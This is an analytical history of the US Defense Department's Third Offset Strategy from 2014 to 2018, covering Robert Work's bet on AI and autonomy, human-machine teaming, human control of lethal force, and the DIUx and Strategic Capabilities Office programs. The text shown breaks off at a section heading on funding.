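# The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy (2014–2018) as a Bet on AI

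## The military problem behind Hagel's 2014 initiative

The Third Offset Strategy was the US Department of Defense's effort from 2014 to 2018 to regain a military advantage over China and Russia. An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of fighting to cancel out an opponent's military strengths, instead of matching its numbers. Officials called this one the third because they counted two earlier ones during the Cold War. It came to depend on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, the ability of machines to carry out tasks without constant human control.

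Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the effort, officially called the Defense Innovation Initiative, on 15 November 2014. Hagel, a former senator from Nebraska, held the office from 27 February 2013 to 17 February 2015. Robert O. (Bob) Work, deputy secretary from 1 May 2014 to 14 July 2017, designed and ran the initiative. Ashton (Ash) Carter, who succeeded Hagel and served until 20 January 2017, backed it.

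Work spent 27 years as a Marine Corps officer, starting in the artillery and retiring as a colonel in 2001. He then joined a think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces much of his later thinking to his time there. In the late 1990s, the center's staff had helped the Pentagon run wargames against a large opponent modeled on a rising China. The opponent had weapons for keeping US forces at a distance, and the players had unmanned vehicles with some autonomy. Work studied those wargames, became under secretary of the Navy in 2009, and took over another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in 2013. The history, written at the RAND Corporation for the Pentagon's history office, draws heavily on interviews with Work and other participants and includes a warning that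 it is not an audit.

### The two Cold War offsets

Work promoted the new strategy largely by recounting the earlier ones. *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) addressed an audience concerned with NATO, and Work began with President Eisenhower's 1953 estimate that the United States and NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and Washington wanted a balanced budget, so the allies would not pay for that many. Eisenhower's New Look strategy cut manpower and relied on the American lead in nuclear weapons, including small ones for battlefield use. By the late 1950s the Army was planning to give battalion commanders a nuclear warhead that Work compared in size to a football.

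The advantage shrank as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear forces. By the 1970s an American threat to use nuclear weapons in response to an invasion of West Germany was hard to believe, because it could end in a general nuclear exchange. Soviet planners had also adapted by planning to attack a single point in the NATO line with successive waves of troops, or echelons, and accept the loss of the first waves, according to *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015). Once their units were deep in NATO's rear, the alliance would hesitate to use nuclear weapons there.

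In the summer of 1973 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now called DARPA, began the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, a study of whether to make nuclear weapons more usable, for instance by making them smaller, or to develop conventional weapons that almost never missed. The Pentagon's leaders chose conventional weapons because they judged the nuclear option still too likely to lead to escalation. From 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the department's research chief, William Perry, had DARPA combine the technologies in a project called Assault Breaker. Aircraft with sensors would find armored columns far behind the front, and ground-launched ballistic missiles would scatter small anti-tank munitions over them to keep the second and third echelons from reaching the battle.

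In a January 2015 talk, Work said that the effort began in 1977 and that DARPA demonstrated the system at White Sands, New Mexico, in 1982. That December, he dated the demonstration to 1977. By 1984 the chief of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could perform the role of tactical nuclear weapons. Stealth aircraft, satellites and computer networks completed what Work called the second offset. In 1991 US forces used much of this technology against Iraq and reduced its Soviet-style armored formations to what Work called "an array of targets."

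The evidence for the offset approach is thinner than Work suggested when he said, "We know it works." Gentile and colleagues point out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either of the first two offsets, so nobody can say whether the technology would have stopped one. The Gulf War is a poor test, because Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet one and later researchers also credited the coalition's leadership and logistics. The idea of a sequence of offsets is also partly a product of hindsight, since no one in the 1950s spoke of a first offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking US intelligence official, told the RAND researchers that the story was a "myth" that gave people permission to think differently.

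One difference matters for a strategy that would rely on AI. According to Gentile and colleagues, the Army doctrines of the second offset used equipment that already existed or breakthroughs that engineers had already proved, and never depended on future or hypothetical technology.

### Parity in guided munitions

The case for a third offset starts from the difference in accuracy between guided and unguided weapons. Work and Brimley (2014) explained in *20YY* that most unguided shells and bombs miss, and miss by more as the range grows, so an army that relies on them needs large numbers of guns, aircraft and troops to be sure of hitting anything. Guided missiles, bombs and shells, which steer themselves to a target, are as accurate at their maximum range as at their minimum. That makes range valuable, but using it requires a battle network, the linked sensors, communications, command posts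 and weapons through which a force finds and strikes targets. Britain had an early one in 1940, when radar stations and human spotters fed information to operations centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

For about 25 years after the Cold War, the United States had a near monopoly on this way of fighting. By 2014 Work believed that this near monopoly was ending, because China and Russia were spending heavily on guided munitions and battle networks of their own. His public wording varied. In January 2015 he said the United States still had "a margin," though it was shrinking. In December he said at least two large states were spending money to reach "rough guided munitions parity." Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's longtime head of net assessment, which compares US forces with those of rivals, had predicted such parity in 1993.

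Parity hurts the United States more than its rivals because US forces "fight away games," as Work put it in the remarks with Palomeros. They have to cross an ocean to defend an ally in Asia or Europe, while China and Russia would be fighting close to home. Pentagon planners called the resulting problem anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of long-range weapons and defenses to keep an outside force from entering a region or operating freely inside it. Work divided the problem into two stages. US forces would first have to break into the region against missile salvos as dense, accurate and far-reaching as their own, then fight an enemy whose conventional weapons were as advanced as theirs. They would face heavy cyberattack and electronic jamming in both stages.

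Work took his examples from current wars. Russia was firing long-range missiles into Syria from ships, submarines and bombers. In eastern Ukraine, commanders told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their turning on a radio, and Russian jamming brought down Ukrainian drones. China had extended its air defenses far enough to threaten aircraft hundreds of miles from its coast. These examples show that the weapons existed and that some worked well against a weaker opponent, but not how a war between great powers would go. Gentile and colleagues present the loss of the American edge as the perception of US planners and do not examine whether intelligence assessments agreed.

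After 2001 the Pentagon focused on counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its leaders lost patience with expensive programs that did not help there. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled Future Combat Systems, the Army's largest modernization program. Meanwhile, potential opponents spent 13 years studying how Americans fought and looking for weaknesses. Some also stole designs. The Chinese military tested its J-20 stealth fighter during a visit by Gates in January 2011. The plane's cockpit looked so much like the American F-22's that officials suspected China had used data stolen from US contractors.

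The Pentagon was also short of money. Work said that it had cut $790 billion from its planned spending between the 2012 and 2015 budgets, while China's defense budget had grown by double digits in nearly every year of the past decade. Hagel warned that sequestration, the automatic cuts Congress had written into law, could cost the department nearly $1 trillion more over ten years. Matching China and Russia missile for missile was therefore as unattractive to the Pentagon as matching Soviet divisions had been to Eisenhower.

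### Deterrence by denial

Regaining the advantage was meant to prevent a war. Work wanted deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that it would fail. The more familiar alternative is to threaten punishment afterward. In the December 2015 speech, Work gave three requirements for deterrence by denial.

The first is technological overmatch, a margin of superiority large enough that an opponent expects to lose. The second is new operational concepts and organizations that turn equipment into an advantage in battle, because technology is "never, never the final answer." Work's example was AirLand Battle, the Army's 1980s doctrine for striking deep behind the Soviet front. The third is demonstration, because a weapon that the opponent has never seen cannot change its calculations. In Work's telling, this is why Assault Breaker mattered so much years before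 anyone used such weapons in a war.

Once a capability has been demonstrated, an opponent can start working on a counter to it. In June 2014, Work's team drew up five lines of effort, one of which was how to balance revealing weapons to deter opponents against concealing them for wartime.

### From "20YY" to the announcement

Work and Shawn Brimley, a former White House strategic planner, had published most of the argument before Work returned to the Pentagon. CNAS released their report, *20YY*, on 22 January 2014. The title leaves the year of the forecast open. They expected US dominance in guided munitions to keep eroding and rising costs to shrink the US force of crewed ships and aircraft. Advances in computing, AI and robotics would meanwhile make unmanned systems cheaper and more capable. Force size would matter again once enemies had guided munitions, and because people were too expensive,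 the United States would have to add machines instead. The result could be a new kind of warfare in which unmanned and autonomous systems do much of the fighting.

Work and Brimley also noticed that consumer and business companies, not defense contractors, were driving the development of most of the technologies they had in mind. Government research had produced the missiles, satellites and stealth aircraft of the Cold War, but any rival could buy these newer technologies on the same commercial market as the United States.

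The name came from Paul Kaminski, who had helped lead the development of stealth in the 1970s. In a recorded talk posted online the same day as *20YY*, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used an "offset strategy" against the Soviet Union. After watching the talk and speaking with Kaminski, Work had the "hook" for an existing argument. He then met with Perry and Marshall. According to Greg Grant, an aide, Work also learned from the 1970s that such a change had to come from the top and address a specific military problem, and that small successes would win over the armed services sooner than orders would.

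Fryer-Biggs (2014), in *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape*, reported Hagel's public support as early as 3 September. A classified briefing from Work then prompted the memo and speech of 15 November. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), from the American Institute of Physics, reproduces the memo's six points:

1. New ways of developing managers and leaders.
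2. A new long-range research and development planning program, named after the one of 1973, to find and field breakthrough technologies.
3. More wargaming, to test other ways of reaching US objectives.
4. New operational concepts.
5. Participation by more of the department, including its policy and intelligence offices and the armed services.
6. More efficient business practices.

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California in 2014, Hagel said the initiative's research program would look for breakthroughs especially in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data, and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. He admitted that the Pentagon no longer controlled the development of such technologies and said it would seek proposals from companies and universities it did not usually deal with. Work would lead a panel of senior officials to advance the initiative.

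AI does not appear in the memo's six points, the speech's list of technologies, or the Pentagon's own news report, *Hagel Announces New Defense Innovation, Reform Efforts* (Pellerin, 2014). The omission is a little surprising, since Work and Brimley had named AI several times in January. Some of the substance was there under other names. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) took "robotics" and "autonomous systems" to mean machines that assess a situation and act on their own, and "big data" to mean algorithms that sift surveillance material before a human analyst sees it. Still, Hagel launched a search for technologies, with autonomy among the candidates, and the explicit bet on AI came later.

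FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), sympathetic colleagues of Work's from CNAS, asked in *Press Note* whether the initiative would drive change or supply talking points. Nine days after the speech, President Obama announced Hagel's resignation.

### Why few officials called China a competitor

The technology in Work's program was arguably less controversial than the foreign policy. The first of the five lines of effort in effect recommended treating China and Russia as strategic competitors and possible enemies, no longer as potential partners. In 2014 that was a minority view in the Obama administration, and Gentile and colleagues call it "somewhat heretical."

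The majority had reasons not to label China an adversary. Since the end of the Cold War, US policy had assumed that trade and diplomacy would gradually open China's economy and political system and give its leaders a stake in international rules. The administration also needed Beijing's help, above all with North Korea's nuclear program and territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and calling China an adversary would risk losing it. The Pentagon was already responding to China's weapons. Its 2010 strategy review had directed the Navy and Air Force to prepare for A2/AD, and in 2012 Carter, then deputy secretary, had set up an office to find quick answers to new Chinese capabilities. Officials disagreed about China's intentions. Even the intelligence agencies had reached no consensus, because China's forces were clearly growing stronger but it was unclear what its leaders meant to do with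 them.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and China's land-building in the South China Sea helped Work's side by making it easier to talk about great-power competition inside the government. According to Work and others, the White House still resisted describing China as a potential adversary until the end of Obama's term. In public, Work set intentions aside. His December 2015 speech borrowed the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that could give the leading power a hard fight in a full-scale conventional war and whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike. By that definition, China and Russia were great powers or soon would be, whatever their leaders wanted. This was a reasonable basis for planning weapons, which take decades to develop, but it did not settle the disagreement between Work and the White House over whether to treat China as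 a potential adversary. The Pentagon did not make competition with China and Russia its official priority until the 2018 National Defense Strategy, under another president.

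## How Work expected AI to restore the American advantage

Hagel had launched a search for many kinds of promising technology. During 2015, Work turned it into a bet on AI and autonomy. He relied mainly on two studies, one by Pentagon researchers and one by outside advisers.

### From a general search to AI

Stephen Welby, a senior Pentagon research official, ran the new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program. In the U.S. Air Force's *DoD seeks future technology via development plan*, he said of US rivals, "People have understood our playbook." The program began in December 2014 with a public call for ideas, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) Request for Information*. Officials wanted technology that could enter formal development within five to ten years and give US forces a significant advantage between 2025 and 2030. Companies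 and universities had to file proposals under space, undersea technology, air dominance and strike, air and missile defense, or "other technology-driven concepts," with no separate category for AI.

The program's work was still secret when Gentile and colleagues wrote their history, so the public has largely had to rely on Work's account of its results. In a November 2015 talk, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he said these results agreed "about 70 to 75 percent of the time" with those of two other Pentagon efforts, one looking for new uses for existing weapons and the other for investments over the next decade. The overlap gave Work "a lot of confidence," but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because all three efforts took place in the same department and addressed the same military problem.

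The more direct case for AI came from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the secretary of defense. In November 2014, the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the board to study autonomy, and it finished gathering information in August 2015. Work was citing the board's conclusion by November 2015, seven months before it was published in the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016).

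The board distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated system follows rules from which it cannot deviate. An autonomous system can devise several courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, based on its information about the world, itself and the situation. The board concluded that advances in AI had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted this was "difficult to quantify."

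Much of the board's evidence was commercial. Payment-card companies used software to check more than 1,200 transactions a second for fraud, and Google had used machine learning to cut by 99.5 percent the number of accounts that spammers took over. Most of the Pentagon's unmanned systems were still remotely controlled. With budgets tight, the board recommended ten demonstration projects and no major new programs. Its members thought that wider use would depend on trust, and that operators needed a way to tell whether a machine was still working within its competence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* pointed out that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

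Work openly acknowledged that this was speculative. In November 2015 he said that every member of the study had told the Pentagon "we can't prove it, but we believe" that AI and autonomy were at an inflection point, and in December he repeated that they were "unable to scientifically prove it." Their judgment of the technology has held up well, as AI has improved enormously in the decade since. But an inflection point in AI did not imply that the United States would gain more from it than China or Russia would.

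By the following April, Work sounded surer. He told an audience in Brussels that AI had "turned that corner" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). Google's AlphaGo had just beaten a champion at the board game Go in four games out of five, years before Work had expected it. He called AI and autonomy the "technological sauce" of the Third Offset, comparing them to the miniature nuclear components of the 1950s and the microprocessors of the 1970s. In May he was more cautious again. According to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), a summary from a Pentagon information center, he said the strategy "basically hypothesizes" that AI will bring a new era of people and machines working together, and that the strategy had no endpoint.

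### The five building blocks

Work planned to put AI into every part of the battle network so that commanders would understand the battle sooner and act first. Autonomous systems would let US forces spread out and fight from farther away. He divided the plan into five "building blocks."

Work expected learning machines, his term for systems that find patterns in data and improve with experience, to warn of covert operations such as that of the "little green men," the Russian soldiers without insignia who seized Crimea in 2014. He called this "nothing more than a big data analytics problem," since Russian soldiers kept posting selfies next to their tanks and missile batteries. In Brussels, Work described a Silicon Valley algorithm that had searched millions of social media posts about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, the airliner that a Russian-made missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. It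 found pictures of a missile battery near the launch site, the missile's trail, and the same battery crossing into Russia. But the people who ran the search knew what event they were investigating, while a warning system would have to detect an operation before anyone knew it was happening.

Work also expected learning machines to respond to attacks that moved too fast for people. He argued that a human operator could not keep up with a determined cyberattack. When a US electronic-warfare aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, the crew had to report it after landing, and specialists would then reproduce it and perhaps later develop a way to jam it. DARPA's ARC and BLADE programs aimed to find the response during the flight. Some of Work's other examples were much less advanced. In Brussels he counted a car's cruise control as AI, although it follows a fixed rule and so is automation by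 the Defense Science Board's definition.

Human-machine collaboration meant machines helping people make better and faster decisions. Work's military example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from its sensors and show the pilot a 360-degree picture inside the helmet. He conceded that the F-35 could not out-turn the older F-16, but he expected it to win because its pilot would make better decisions.

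Work's favorite example came from chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Work thought a 2005 tournament mattered more, because two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers to win its $20,000 prize. In such a team, which chess players call a "centaur," the software advises and the human chooses the move. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, thought this arrangement would appeal to a military uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force. Sadler (2016), a Navy captain, claimed in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* that people paired with computers and using better processes "can prevail over any competitor."

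The chess example is now out of date. By 2025 a free chess program on an ordinary computer could beat any grandmaster, and a human partner who overruled it was more likely to weaken its play than to improve it. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, almost every game ended in a draw. The 2005 result now looks like a stage on the way to programs that no longer needed human help. War differs from chess because commanders have incomplete information and no fixed rules. Work also made a related and better argument for keeping people involved in November 2015, when he warned that algorithms use old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy.

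Assisted human operations meant giving people equipment that helps them carry out a task, much as a car helps its driver by beeping when it drifts out of the lane. Soldiers would get wearable electronics, combat apps, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work distinguished this from enhancing the people themselves, such as genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. In December 2015 he said that America's adversaries were already pursuing enhancement, and that it "scares the crap out of us." A year later, in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he said only that he could "easily see" them doing so.

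In human-machine combat teaming, people and unmanned systems carry out an operation together. The Army's Apache helicopter already worked with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Work wanted to go much further. He wanted large unmanned submarines to release smaller ones that would form networks. He also wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm of drones, when a single drone had previously needed several operators.

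In November 2015 Work also said that if the first one through a breach in ten years "isn't a fricking robot, shame on us." In December he changed "robot" to "an unmanned system." Ukraine has come closer to this than the United States. In July 2025 its 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with only drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, and that the surviving defenders had surrendered to the machines. Gentile and colleagues describe an earlier indoor version for the Navy SEALs that paired a small drone to blow open a door with another to map the room before anyone entered. But in 2025, when the ten years were up, US Army engineers were still experimenting with robots for breaching minefields and obstacles, and crewed vehicles remained their standard equipment. Work was right about what unmanned systems could do but too optimistic about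 how soon US ground forces would rely on them. Many of the machines in Ukraine were also steered remotely by people, so they are weaker evidence about autonomy.

The remaining building block was network-enabled weapons that could keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, for example, to operate without GPS. Work compared this to the Cold War, when engineers had to protect every major system against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

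### Seven missiles and a learning network

A learning network was to connect the five building blocks. Work illustrated it in December 2015 with an attack by seven missiles on a group of enemy warships. One missile flies high and records how the ships defend themselves. If it detects a defense that is not in its library, it immediately reports this over the network. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who adjusts the software of the next seven missiles, which should then be more effective. By contrast, the crew of a jamming aircraft had to land before anyone could start work on a new signal.

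Each step could fail. The report has to get through enemy jamming, the learning machine has to draw the right lesson from perhaps a single observation, and the update has to reach the missiles without giving hackers a way in. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon that anyone could perfect and protect such a network. He answered that good design and learning defenses made it possible. He also called it "a requirement," which explains why he wanted the network but is not evidence that it would work.

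Sadler also pointed out that constant communication between machines gives an enemy more openings, so commanders under attack would want machines that communicate less and do more on their own. But the learning network needed constant communication. By December 2016 Work was also worried that an enemy could tamper with a learning machine and teach it the wrong things. He had by then asked the Defense Science Board for a second study, on countering AI and autonomy.

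### Human control of lethal force

Work promised repeatedly that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period." He made an exception for defense at machine speed, which covered cyberattacks, jamming and incoming missiles. The Navy's Aegis combat system had included an automatic mode since 1986, and Work thought a crew would need it if 60 missiles came in at two or three times the speed of sound. A person would still switch it on and set its limits.

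Work's idea of human control over offensive weapons left much of the choice to the machine. At Brookings he told a story from the Pacific War, in which an air group commander ordered pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on. Work said that people would give autonomous weapons the same kind of list and tell them to "go out and hit one of them." The human would choose the types of target and their order, and the weapon would pick the actual ship. In Brussels he had ruled out a weapon that surveys a group of people and picks one to shoot. He did not say in either talk where the line between these cases lay. He also called the same weapons both "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" in his December 2015 speech.

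### American people against foreign automation

Work expected the United States to do well in an AI competition mainly because of its people. He argued that authoritarian governments see their soldiers as the weak link and would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions," while Americans would use AI to make people more effective. The Soviet Union had planned a fully automated battle network, and Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, had recently predicted robotic units that could fight independently. US forces, by contrast, had built their networks around people, with chat rooms where pilots coming off a mission could tell others what had worked.

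The evidence for this is thin, as Work partly recognized by calling the argument a hypothesis. It consists of one Soviet concept and one forecast, and Gerasimov had said only that such a unit was possible. Work's exception for machine-speed defense also shows that democracies will automate when speed matters enough. If speed came to decide more of the fighting, authoritarian states' distrust of their own soldiers might even push them toward the better design. The argument therefore depends on whether human judgment is worth the time it takes, which nobody had tested in combat between equal opponents using AI.

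Work also did not promise that the advantage would last. Freedberg had called people the one American strength that China could not simply copy or steal. When a questioner asked Work about this in December 2015, he said the United States would start with "a marked advantage," but that if rivals began letting junior leaders experiment and fail, "that's going to be a problem." He hoped that copying the American approach would eventually make authoritarian armed forces, and even their societies, more democratic, but he gave no example of this having happened.

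### A fast leader without a lasting edge

The technology would be even harder to keep from rivals, because anyone could buy it commercially. In the 1970s the Pentagon could invest in advanced information technology knowing that the Soviet Union could not follow. In December 2015 Work said the Pentagon could no longer assume this about its rivals. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major power had access to radios, aircraft and motor vehicles, and the advantage went to those who combined them best. He expected many "fast followers" and accepted that as long as the United States was a "fast leader."

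Work told the same audience that "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage," although he ended by hoping that Congress would help maintain one. Sadler also expected any edge to be temporary, because China and Russia were investing in autonomous weapons too. This was realistic, but it made the Third Offset a much smaller promise than its predecessors, since the United States would have to keep outpacing its rivals to stay ahead.

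The Pentagon also had to buy and adopt technology quickly, which it did badly. Sadler noted that the F-35 was seven years behind schedule. In 1973 the Pentagon brought in the best people from industry to run its planning boards. Work complained in November 2015 that he could not do the same, because approving one person would take 19 months and the rules on advisory committees would force him to hold open meetings.

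### Technology before people and concepts

Some critics thought Work was neglecting training, personnel and the human nature of war. Brimley, his co-author on *20YY*, raised their criticism with him in December 2015, asking whether he was putting "the technological cart before the horse." Work replied that the purpose was to make people more effective in combat, and repeated his point that technology needs new concepts. Germany had created blitzkrieg by combining the radio, the airplane and the motor vehicle and training its soldiers to use them.

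A month earlier he had given an example from the US Navy. Its carrier officers experimented constantly between the wars and won at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. Its submarine force had trained captains as scouts and never asked what would happen if their mission changed, so they needed two years to adapt when the Navy ordered them to attack shipping without restriction.

These examples support the principle, but Work's program did not yet follow it. He had five categories of technology but no doctrine comparable to AirLand Battle, and he called choosing technologies "the first step." He admitted the department had spent less time on "the last tactical mile," where infantry would face guided munitions, than on breaking into a distant region. The Army had met a similar problem in 1956, when it reorganized its divisions to scatter under nuclear attack and regroup to fight. It gave up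 after about five years because the technology could not support the idea. Work planned to develop his concepts through wargames, experiments and demonstrations. That is a sensible approach when the technology is new, but the critics' description of the program was fairly accurate in 2015.

### Whether the strategy was about AI at all

The strategy's leaders gave what Gentile and colleagues call "contradictory views" of its technology. Some, above all Work, named AI, machine learning and autonomous vehicles. Others did not mind which technologies emerged as long as they came with new ways of fighting, and Work sometimes took this position too. Raj Shah, who took over the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office in 2016, rejected the idea that any one technology, or even several, could amount to a new offset. He cared more about how quickly the department could absorb whatever companies invented.

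At Brookings in December 2016, Work said the Defense Science Board had told him that AI and autonomy were the one competition the United States had to dominate. He also said "we don't know the destination" of the strategy, and that the biosciences might turn out to be bigger. He reconciled the two positions by describing AI as the most important thing to do first. The ambiguity helped hold a coalition together, but it made the strategy hard to judge. Officials who thought it was about AI would want money concentrated there, while those who thought it was about innovation in general could count almost any new weapon as progress.

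## What the Pentagon built and funded under Ash Carter

Ash Carter became defense secretary in February 2015, three months after Hagel's announcement. He had started out as a physicist and had already run the Pentagon's weapons buying and served as deputy secretary. He supported Work's effort with new offices and more money, and he attended its meetings. But Carter's idea of innovation was broader than Work's, and AI was a smaller part of it.

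### Carter's broader idea of innovation

In an April 2015 lecture at Stanford University on "rewiring the Pentagon," Carter announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office that would look for new technology in Silicon Valley and eventually help startups find military work, according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. He also announced a team of software specialists for the Pentagon and a pilot project with In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investment firm that the CIA created in 1999 to back startups. In the Belfer Center's *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, Carter recalled learning that no defense secretary had visited Silicon Valley in almost 20 years.

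In 2016 Carter created the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. By the end of October Carter had accepted three of its first suggestions. Two of them, recruiting more computer scientists and appointing a chief innovation officer, were not directly about AI. The third was to hold prize competitions in machine learning, starting with computer vision.

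Carter gave his fullest account of the strategy on 28 October 2016, in *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"* (Carter, 2016). He praised Work for leading the strategy but treated technology as one of four kinds of innovation, along with operations, organization and people, and called people the most important. AI and machine learning came at the end of a list of nine fields that also included biotechnology and undersea warfare. He said the Pentagon was "seeding these investments in lots of different technologies" because it did not yet know where an offset would come from, and that the result might not be a traditional offset at all.

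Carter started from the Pentagon's access to companies and skilled people rather than from the battle network, as Work had. His personnel program, the Force of the Future, made it easier for technical experts to move between the Pentagon and industry, and extended parental leave to retain service members. He also opened all combat jobs to women so that the armed forces could recruit from the whole population. He concentrated less on great powers than Work did, listing North Korea, Iran and the Islamic State as challenges alongside Russia and China, and said the department could not choose among them.

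The two approaches were compatible, since Work needed commercial AI and Carter was building ways to buy it. Spreading money across many fields was also reasonable if nobody knew which would matter, but it meant the Pentagon never had to decide how much to bet on AI in particular.

### The panel and the Breakfast Club

Work steered the strategy through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel (ACDP), the group of senior officials that Hagel had announced. In October 2016, USNI News reported that its heads were Work, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Stephanie O'Sullivan from the intelligence agencies. The panel met every three months, usually with 15 to 20 people, including representatives of the armed services and the regional commands. O'Sullivan told Gentile and colleagues that it helped the intelligence agencies better understand what the Pentagon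 wanted from them.

A working group called the Breakfast Club, which met twice a month on Wednesday mornings, did the panel's preparatory work. Its members were mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank who had direct access to their bosses. When the panel gave a task to part of the department, the club coordinated the work, reviewed the drafts and helped set the agenda for the panel's next meeting. It also checked Work's speeches and briefings for Congress. Ylli Bajraktari, an aide to Work, estimated that at first a third of the members believed in the strategy, a third came under orders, and a third were curious skeptics.

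Work also had the Pentagon's cost-assessment office review where US forces lacked capabilities, especially against A2/AD, and turn the results into investment choices. The office often studied how to connect one service's sensors to another's weapons, because the Army could not get its own sensors close enough to find targets. Work held the office strictly to this focus and refused when it wanted RAND to study suicide among service members.

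Work and Selva moved some of the armed services' money into a central fund for wargaming. Anyone who wanted a grant had to post preliminary findings in a shared archive, because the services had not been sharing their results. According to Selva, this produced many applications and a large archive. Neither is evidence that the games changed what the services bought, and the services remained the strategy's most reluctant participants.

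The panel also supervised three "pathfinder" projects meant to show early results. One used AI to help analysts search satellite images for signs of North Korea's long-range missiles. Another was a space operations center where the military and intelligence agencies shared information. The Pentagon made it permanent in 2017 as the National Space Defense Center. The third was Project Maven, which Work did not launch until April 2017.

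### How DIUx bought technology

DIUx opened in Silicon Valley in August 2015 and struggled at first. In May 2016 Carter replaced its director, George Duchak, with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company. Shah reported directly to Carter and had a budget and freedom to act that Duchak had lacked. DIUx soon expanded to Boston and Austin.

DIUx's founders borrowed In-Q-Tel's practice of turning classified problems into unclassified ones that ordinary companies could work on. In-Q-Tel deterred some companies by taking a share of those it backed, so DIUx offered contracts instead. DIUx could also give startups access to military test ranges and introduce them to large defense contractors.

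DIUx would not start a contract until it had a military customer willing to pay part of the cost. It might put in $1 million, for example, and the customer $2 million. Shah reasoned that if a service could not find a couple of million dollars for something, "it wasn't a real priority." DIUx signed contracts an average of 60 days after requesting proposals and expected delivery within six months.

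The room-mapping drone project began when the Navy SEALs asked for better body armor, because the first person through a door on a raid was often wounded or killed. Armor that was strong enough proved impractical, so DIUx sent the SEALs to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that scanned a room with lasers and located the people inside. The contract cost $1.5 million, and Shah said the SEALs had the technology within a few months.

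Gentile and colleagues considered this a good innovation but found nothing in DIUx's work on the scale the name Third Offset implied. Shah did not really disagree. He chose small projects to prove that the Pentagon could buy differently, because it would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal outright. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) noted that some analysts regarded DIUx as the strategy's real innovation. Faster buying helps with AI because commercial products change quickly. But the Pentagon requested only $45 million for DIUx in 2017, so DIUx could not have put AI throughout the force by itself.

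### New uses for old weapons

Carter set up the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) in 2012 to counter new Chinese weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work dated the beginning of Third Offset thinking to the office's creation, according to a 2015 Department of Defense transcript. The SCO's budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, and the Pentagon requested $902 million for 2017.

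The SCO's director, Will Roper, had three methods: giving a weapon a completely different mission, linking separate systems to do something new together, and adding commercial technology. The office's best-known project used the first method, adapting the SM-6, an air-defense missile, to hit ships as well, reportedly at modest cost. After the Cold War, the Navy had filled its ships' launch tubes mainly with air-defense and land-attack missiles, and its remaining anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, had less range than newer Russian and Chinese ones. In October 2016 Carter revealed a similar project to put an existing seeker on the nose of the Army's ATACMS missile so that it could hit moving ships up to 300 kilometers away.

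These projects addressed the problem of fighting near China's coast, and the military could field them within a few years. Most had little to do with AI. The main exception was swarms of small drones in the air and on the water, which Carter said had taken "a large step forward just this week." The SCO was arguably the most practical part of the strategy, but its success supports the case for clever engineering with existing weapons more than Work's case for learning machines.

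### How much money went to the bet

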